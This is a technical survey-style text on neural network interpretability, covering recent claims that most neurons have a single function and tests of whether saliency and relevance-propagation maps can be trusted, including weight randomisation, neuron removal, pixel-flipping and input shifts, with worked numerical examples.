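In October 2026, Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* challenged the view that most neurons are polysemantic. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped establish that view. One of its best-known examples was a neuron in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers explained such neurons by superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones.

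Cammarata now thinks the main causes were flaws in old network designs and weak tools. In InceptionV1, an early image network, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. After improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent were. For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent of neurons have one main function, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. Another 7 percent or so have two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained.

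Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to gradual growth. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think its responses were arbitrary. The percentages come from preliminary checks, and Cammarata warns that they depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job.

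*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, supports a more cautious version of this claim. The researchers sorted each neuron's activity in a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model by the neurons that drive it and the neurons that use its output. Most neurons had a single role or one dominant role. Given a short description of a neuron, another model could distinguish passages that activate it from random text with 95 percent accuracy. But the researchers also found some neurons that they call "genuinely polysemantic".

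In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic in November 2026, Shone and Dunlap looked at what a neuron adds to the output instead of what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" both in a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic from its inputs because the two topics have little in common, but it contributes the same thing in both prompts. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

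This favors filtering, because each filtered map covers a single input. A map through the "John" neuron might highlight "password" in one prompt and "Gospel" in the other, and both maps would correctly show why the model produced the name.

In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. When the researchers used them to change a model's behaviour, they worked about as well as trained methods.

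The number of neurons is also a problem. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of the activations they tested in their model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same rise in 23 open models and measured how many neurons each had to keep for each token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. A table of neurons and input groups would therefore need about twenty times as many rows for the largest model as for the smallest, even if each neuron had only one meaning.

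## Testing whether pooled and filtered scores can be trusted

Pooled and filtered scores can add up perfectly and still misdescribe the network. Researchers therefore choose a different neuron or class, randomise the network's weights, remove inputs or neurons, or shift the input slightly, and check whether the scores respond as they should. Different methods often do best on different tests, because the tests check different properties.

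### Choosing a different neuron or class

Filtering is useful only if the maps for different neurons differ. Mahendran and Vedaldi tested this in AlexNet, an early image network. They ran a photograph through the network and kept the switches and the pattern of active neurons from that forward pass fixed. Then they started the backward pass from the most active neuron, another neuron picked at random, or a random positive mixture of all the neurons in the layer. They did this for the plain gradient, deconvolution and a hybrid with the same ReLU rule as guided backpropagation. The maps barely differed between starting points, especially when the backward pass started near the output.

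They concluded that the picture depends mainly on the record of the forward pass and only slightly on the chosen neuron. That record contains a lot of information about the image. When they trained networks to reconstruct photographs from it, the error was 46 percent lower with both the switches and the pattern of active neurons than with the pattern alone, and 15 percent lower than with the switches alone.

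This seems to contradict the occlusion check by Zeiler and Fergus, in which a feature map's activity dropped when a grey square covered the structure in its deconvolution map. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, that structure was the dog's face, and covering it changed the predicted label to "tennis ball". But the check only shows that the map lies on the right part of the image, not that another neuron's map would look different. A neuron in a convolutional layer also receives input from only part of the image, so its map stays within that part regardless of the method. A stricter check would compare the deconvolution maps of two feature maps and cover a place where only one of the deconvolution maps is strong.

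Mahendran and Vedaldi also used the maps to separate the main object from the background in 4,276 photographs. With AlexNet, the plain gradient labeled 82.8 percent of the pixels correctly and the hybrid 82.3 percent. Deconvolution reached 75.9 percent, below the 79.0 percent for a fixed blob that ignored the photograph. The gradient and the hybrid therefore helped find the object, even though their maps hardly depended on the chosen neuron.

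Nie and colleagues ran a similar test with classes. For each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs, they made maps for two randomly chosen classes and measured the distance between the maps. In a trained VGG-16 network, this distance was much larger for the gradient than for deconvolution or guided backpropagation. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, but the deconvolution and guided backpropagation maps hardly changed.

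The results of the two studies match for deconvolution and guided backpropagation but not for the gradient. Part of the disagreement may come from how the maps were compared. Two noisy maps can differ at almost every pixel and still highlight the same object, so the pixel-by-pixel distance between them is large even though a person sees little difference. Nie and colleagues also found large distances between gradient maps in a network with random weights, where the classes mean nothing. A large distance therefore shows that a map changes with the chosen class, but the change may not be informative.

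### Why altered gradients redraw the image

Nie and colleagues explain their results with a theorem about a simple network. It has one convolutional layer with N filters, a ReLU and a fully connected output layer, and all its weights are random draws from a normal distribution centred on zero. If N is large enough, the guided backpropagation map for class k is approximately the image itself:

s_k(x) ≈ x

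The class k does not appear on the right-hand side, so every class gets the same map.

This happens because, for each small patch of the image, guided backpropagation adds up the filters that responded to the patch and have a positive output weight. Suppose a patch has two pixels with values (1, 0), and the filters are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Only (1, 1) and (1, −1) respond, and they add up to (2, 0), which is the patch at twice its strength. With many random filters, the parts of the filters that don't match the patch cancel in the same way. Combining the overlapping patches then reproduces the whole image.

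The other two methods return noise in this network. The gradient also keeps negative output weights, so the filters are summed with random signs and the patch cancels out. Deconvolution includes filters that did not respond, and in the example all four filters add up to (0, 0).

A max-pooling layer makes deconvolution redraw the image too, though imperfectly. The layer rarely selects an inactive neuron, so its switches block most of the filters that did not respond. This imperfect redrawing may explain the texture-like patterns in deconvolution's maps.

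This works with a realistic number of filters only if the filters are small. For colour filters of 3 by 3 pixels, on the order of a thousand are enough to keep the error below 0.1. In an experiment with random weights, 256 filters of 7 by 7 pixels gave a recognisable picture of a cat. A fully connected network with 4,096 hidden neurons gave only noise. Even 70,000 hidden neurons on a smaller version of the image did not match a convolutional layer with 64 filters.

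The theorem does not cover trained networks, whose filters respond only to certain patches, such as those with edges. Nie and colleagues argue that in these networks the altered methods partly redraw the image, and that the class still has little effect on the result. As evidence, they kept the trained convolutional layers of VGG-16 but gave random weights to the fully connected layers, which turn the detected features into a class. The guided backpropagation map stayed almost the same.

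### Randomising the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this kind of experiment into a general test. They replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared each new map with the original. If a map explains what the network has learned, it should change as the trained weights are replaced.

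The same test works on paper. Suppose someone replaces the output weights of the worked network, (3, −1, 1), with (2, −3, 1). For the input (1, 3, 1), the output changes from 5 to −6, and the maps change as follows:

| Method | Original weights | New weights |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis | (16, 4, 25) | (25, 1, 64) |
| Simple Taylor expansion, basic rule | (4, 6, −5) | (5, −3, −8) |
| Deconvolution | (4, 1, −3) | (3, 0, −2) |
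| Guided backpropagation | (3, 3, −3) | (2, 2, −2) |
| Relevance propagation, α = 1, β = 0 | (1.25, 3.75, 0) | (−1.5, −4.5, 0) |
| Relevance propagation, α = 2, β = 1 | (10, 9, −14) | (−12, −10.8, 16.8) |

In the last three rows, only the scale or sign of the whole map changes, so the proportions between the inputs and each group's share of the total stay the same. This happens because, both before and after the change, h₁ is the only active neuron with a positive output weight and h₂ is the only one with a negative output weight. In larger networks, the rules can distribute scores across more neurons, but experiments show a similar effect.

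Adebayo and colleagues tested whether the maps changed when layers of large and small image networks were given random weights. The gradient maps changed, so they passed the test. Guided backpropagation maps did not change, no matter how many layers had random weights. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that involves no training.

With gradient times input, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, because multiplying by the input puts the image back into the map. But the rank correlation between the signed scores before and after randomisation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers had random weights. Pooling sums these signed scores, so someone who only looks at the picture may miss a change that shows up in the group totals.

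In another test, the researchers trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95 percent of them. Such a network has not learned what makes a 0 look like a 0, but its guided backpropagation map for an image of a 0 still gave positive scores to most of the digit.

### Relevance rules that ignore later layers

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, extended the tests to relevance propagation. They also found a bug in the earlier study's code that had kept the guided backpropagation maps identical even after the early layers were randomized. After the bug was corrected, the maps still did not depend on the last layer.

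Several relevance rules failed as well. In VGG-16 with α = 1 and β = 0, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical, although the photograph showed both a cat and a dog. A test on 200 images measured the structural similarity between the map for the correct class and the map for a random class, where 1 means the maps are identical. The methods that ignored later layers scored very close to 1, while the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

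With α = 1 and β = 0, the cause is repeated mixing without negative shares. Take layers of two neurons, in which each neuron passes three quarters of its relevance to the neuron directly below and one quarter to the other:

| Layers passed | All relevance starts on the left | All relevance starts on the right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.75, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.75) |
| 2 | (0.625, 0.375) | (0.375, 0.625) |
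| 5 | (0.516, 0.484) | (0.484, 0.516) |

After five layers, the two starting points are hard to tell apart. Sixt and colleagues prove that long products of matrices without negative entries converge in this way under fairly general conditions. The basic rule avoids the problem because some of its shares are negative. DeepLIFT, in which positive and negative contributions can influence each other, also avoids it. The common setting α = 2 and β = 1 has negative shares too, but its maps still converged in the experiments. Higher values reduced the convergence in VGG-16, but the maps were noisy.

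One of their measurements tests filtering almost directly. They replaced the relevance at a chosen layer with one set of random numbers, then with another, and followed both signals down to the input. This resembles filtering to different neurons, which also changes only the signal at the chosen layer. For every method except the basic rule and DeepLIFT, the two signals became nearly parallel, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 in most cases.

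In convolutional layers, however, they measured the similarity at each position separately. Two filtered maps can therefore differ in how much relevance each part of the image gets, even if the fine detail within each part is the same. Filtered maps from such a rule may correctly place one feature on a bird's head and another on its wings, but their fine detail gives little information about how the two features differ.

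Many users apply the basic rule in the fully connected layers and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers. In VGG-16, this combination made the maps change when the weights were randomized, but mostly by making whole areas stronger or weaker. It did not solve the problem in ResNet-50, whose last convolutional layers already combine information from most of the image.

Sixt and colleagues suggest that few people noticed the problem because most photographs in the standard datasets show a single object. If a cat is the only object in a photograph, a map that ignores the class still highlights the cat.

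### Objections to the randomisation test

Binder, Weber and colleagues replied to these results in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022). Several of them had helped to invent relevance propagation, so they had a stake in the outcome. In each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they covered the 30 highest-scoring regions with blurred patches and measured how much the prediction dropped. Guided backpropagation and several relevance rules clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, which is nearly the reverse of the ranking from the randomisation test.

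They give two main reasons for the discrepancy. One is that noisy maps score well on the test. Two maps of random noise have nothing in common, so a method that returned a new random map every time would get almost the best possible score. Gradient maps of deep networks resemble noise, which raises their scores without showing that they explain the network better.

A network with random upper layers still has much in common with the original. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no upper layer can make the lake affect the output. Strongly active neurons also tend to stay important when the weights above them are randomized. Suppose the activations in one group of neurons are at least ten times as large as those in another group of the same size. By the researchers' formula, the weaker group has only about a 3 percent chance of outweighing the stronger one under new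 random weights.

Skip connections preserve even more of the signal. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, the class scores stayed strongly correlated with the original ones because most of the signal bypassed that layer. A good map should therefore hardly change. They separated the relevance passing through the skip connection from the relevance passing through the randomised layer, and only the relevance through the randomised layer changed much.

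They accept that a map should depend on the weights, but recommend using the test only as a pass-or-fail check, not to rank the methods that pass. This is sensible, but it doesn't answer the criticism from Sixt and colleagues, who compared the maps for two classes without changing the trained network. If a map is the same for "cat" and "dog", it can't explain why the network preferred one to the other.

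The result also depends on the images and on how researchers make the comparison. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Both the gradient and guided backpropagation passed, because their maps highlighted the relevant object and differed from the maps of a random network. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods with unmodified gradients responded to random weights, but that the results varied with how those weights were drawn.

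*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that the altered maps represent the input information the network used in its decision, rather than a score for each input. If this is right, the maps can still be useful as pictures, but adding up their values over a region has no clear meaning.

### Removing inputs and neurons

Removal is the most direct test of a pooled or filtered total. One sets a group of inputs to zero, or switches off a neuron, and compares the change in the output with the score. With the basic rule, the worked network gives:

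| Part removed | New output | Lost contribution | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| B (x₃) | 10 | −5 | −5 |
| A (x₁ and x₂) | −2 | 7 | 10 |
| h₁ | −4 | 9 | 9 |
| h₂ | 9 | −4 | −4 |

The score for B matches exactly because the network stays in the same linear region as x₃ falls from 1 to 0. Throughout this change, h₁ and h₂ remain active and h₃ remains inactive, so the gradient stays at −5.

The score for A does not match the drop in the output because removing x₁ and x₂ switches h₁ off. Its sum becomes −1, which the ReLU turns into 0, so h₁ falls by 3 instead of 4 and lowers the output by 9 instead of 12. h₂ falls from 4 to 2, which raises the output by 2 as expected. In total, the output drops by 7, which is 3 less than the score.

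The scores for h₁ and h₂ match because the output neuron only adds up what it receives.

The effect of a removal depends on what else is missing, so a mismatch does not always mean that the score is wrong. If x₃ is already zero, removing A lowers the output from 10 to 0, which matches the score of 10. If A is already missing, removing B raises the output by only 2. Removing x₁ alone lowers the output by 4 and removing x₂ alone lowers it by 5, but removing both lowers it by 7 instead of 9, so no single set of scores can match all these experiments.

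The check can still reveal rules that give a group a misleading score. With α = 1 and β = 0, B has a score of 0, although removing it changes the output by 5. With α = 2 and β = 1, B has a score of −14. Guided backpropagation gives A a score of 6, which is closer to the measured 7 than the basic rule's 10. This is a coincidence, because if all the inputs double, removing A lowers the output by 14, while the guided score stays at 6.

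The result also depends on the replacement value, just as Taylor scores depend on the root point. If that value is zero and zero means black, removal leaves a black patch, which the network can respond to as if it were an object.

### Pixel-flipping

Removing every possible group from a photograph is impractical, so researchers usually remove pixels or small regions in order of relevance, as in the earlier test of PRCA. *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) describes this test, which is usually called pixel-flipping. A smaller area under the curve of outputs again means a better ranking.

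In the worked network, setting the inputs to zero one by one gives these curves:

| Ranking | Order of removal | Output at the start and after each step |
|---|---|---|
| Simple Taylor expansion | x₂, x₁, x₃ | 5, 0, −2, 0 |
| Deconvolution | x₁, x₂, x₃ | 5, 1, −2, 0 |
| Sensitivity analysis | x₃, x₁, x₂ | 5, 10, 6, 0 |

Sensitivity analysis does worst because it ranks x₃ first, and removing x₃ raises the output. Relevance propagation with α = 1 and β = 0 ranks the inputs in the same order as simple Taylor expansion, so it gets the same curve, even though the two methods' scores for x₃ differ by 5. Pixel-flipping tests only the order of the scores, so it cannot confirm that a group's total is the right size. Checking pooled scores also requires removing whole groups.

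Samek and colleagues ran the first large comparison of this kind, using 5,040 photographs from each of three collections. They replaced up to 100 regions of 9 by 9 pixels, or 15.7 percent of the image, with random colours, and repeated this ten times. Relevance propagation lowered the class score fastest in all three collections, and deconvolution came second. On one collection, sensitivity analysis did worse than choosing regions at random. The researchers suggest that the network's gradients were less reliable there because it had been trained on a different collection.

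Montavon and colleagues reached a similar result on handwritten digits by blackening the most relevant 4-by-4-pixel squares. The regions found by the deep Taylor rules were more important than those found by sensitivity analysis or simple Taylor expansion. Developers of relevance propagation chose the test in both studies, but the test does not depend on whether a method conserves the output.

The main weakness of pixel-flipping is that it creates images unlike any the network saw in training. The output may drop because the image is unfamiliar rather than because an important feature is missing. Samek and colleagues chose random colours to treat all regions equally and avoid assumptions about what an image should look like, but Montavon and colleagues advise keeping the altered images as natural as possible.

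*Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that rankings of attribution methods depend strongly on how the tester replaces the removed pixels. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) replaces them with plausible content from an image generator. It also removes random pixels as a control, to show how much of the drop comes from the damage itself. Its new measure separated good methods from random choice more clearly than measures using older replacements did. For vision transformers, its rankings agreed with those from blurring or average colours, which suggests that these networks cope better with unnatural images than convolutional networks do.

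Another remedy is to retrain the network on images with the selected pixels missing, a test called ROAR. Sixt and colleagues report that Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation both did worse in this test than choosing pixels at random, although guided backpropagation did well in the study by Binder and colleagues. But a retrained network can learn to use other pixels, so ROAR measures whether the removed pixels held information that the remaining ones lack. Pixel-flipping measures whether the original network relied on the removed pixels.

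### Shifting the input slightly

If two inputs are almost the same and the network treats them almost the same, their explanations should be similar too. Montavon and colleagues measure this continuity by dividing the change in the scores by the change in the input and looking for the largest ratio:

max ‖R(x) − R(x′)‖₁ / ‖x − x′‖₂

The ratio is the sum of the absolute changes in all scores divided by the distance between the inputs. In the earlier example, where x₂ falls from 0.51 to 0.49, the ratio is 650 for sensitivity analysis, 101 for simple Taylor expansion and 1 for relevance propagation with α = 1 and β = 0.

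Montavon and colleagues also tested pooled scores by moving a handwritten 2 from left to right across the input of a trained network and adding up the scores in each quarter of the image. The network's output varied fairly little. One would expect the relevance to shift smoothly from the left quarters to the right ones, and with the deep Taylor rules it more or less did. With sensitivity analysis and simple Taylor expansion, the totals for the quarters jumped up and down.

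Pooling therefore doesn't reliably remove the jumps of gradient methods, although it can hide them. In the worked network, the simple Taylor score of x₁ jumps from 4 to 5 at the boundary, while that of x₂ falls by about 1. Both inputs belong to A, so A's total hardly changes, from 5.02 to 5. If x₁ were a group of its own, the jump would still be visible.

Continuity is a weak test by itself, because a map that never changes passes it. The rule with α = 1 and β = 0 scores well on continuity, but it hardly responds to the choice of class in deep networks. A stable total is reassuring only if tests have also shown that the method responds to changes that matter.

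### How the methods rank in 2026

*Playing the network backward*, which comes mainly from research groups in Berlin, compared many methods on current image networks. It chose the settings of each method on a separate set of images, according to how well the maps located objects. Some of the results for the vision transformer ViT-B/16, on up to 565 test photographs, were:

| Method | Pixel-flipping (lower is better) | Relevance on the object (higher is better) | Largest change under small shifts (lower is better) |
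|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 8.08 | 0.41 | 1.29 |
| Relevance propagation, gamma rule | 6.64 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| AttnLRP | 6.43 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Relevance propagation, α = 2, β = 1 | 6.97 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| New variant of the alpha-beta rule | 7.48 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

Relevance propagation scores better than the gradient in every column, but no single version scores best in all of them. The new variant concentrates relevance on the strongest paths through the network, which puts more of it on the object but makes the map less stable and less accurate about which pixels affect the output. According to the paper, sharper maps can leave out evidence outside the object that the network uses.

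The pattern is the same on older networks. The epsilon rule did best at pixel-flipping on VGG-16 and the gamma rule did best on ResNet-50, while the new variants assigned the most relevance to the object. The main comparison leaves out deconvolution and guided backpropagation, so they can still be judged only by the older tests, which conflict.

The randomisation problem also remains. After every layer of ViT-B/16 was randomised, the map from α = 2 and β = 1 still had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the original, the highest of all the methods. But the paths that relevance took through the network had changed about as much as possible. Adding up the paths into pixel scores obscured this change. This suggests that scores for hidden neurons may reveal differences that don't appear in the finished map, which would be another reason to filter before pooling.

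### A short checking procedure

The following checks need only a few extra passes through the network:

1. *Write down the choices.* Record the output, the rule, the reference point, the groups and the way of combining scores. Sarpong and Commey trace many failures of attribution methods to choices that nobody stated.
2. *Check the sums.* Compare the group totals with the output and the filtered maps with the full map. Look for biases or skip connections that explain any gap.
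3. *Change the target.* Make the map again for a rival class, and filter it to another neuron in the same layer. Compare the signed group scores as well as the pictures.
4. *Randomise the output layer.* The proportions between the groups should change if the output does. Treat the result as pass or fail.
5. *Remove what scored highest.* Take out the group or switch off the neuron, and compare the effect with its score. For inputs, try at least two replacement values and also remove a random group of the same size.
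6. *Shift the input slightly.* If the output stays nearly the same but the group totals jump, report their range over several shifted copies instead of a single value.

A map that does not depend on the target or the weights should not be used to explain the prediction, though it may still help locate an object. A mismatch after removal needs a closer look before the score is rejected, because removing an input may have switched off a neuron, as removing A did to h₁.
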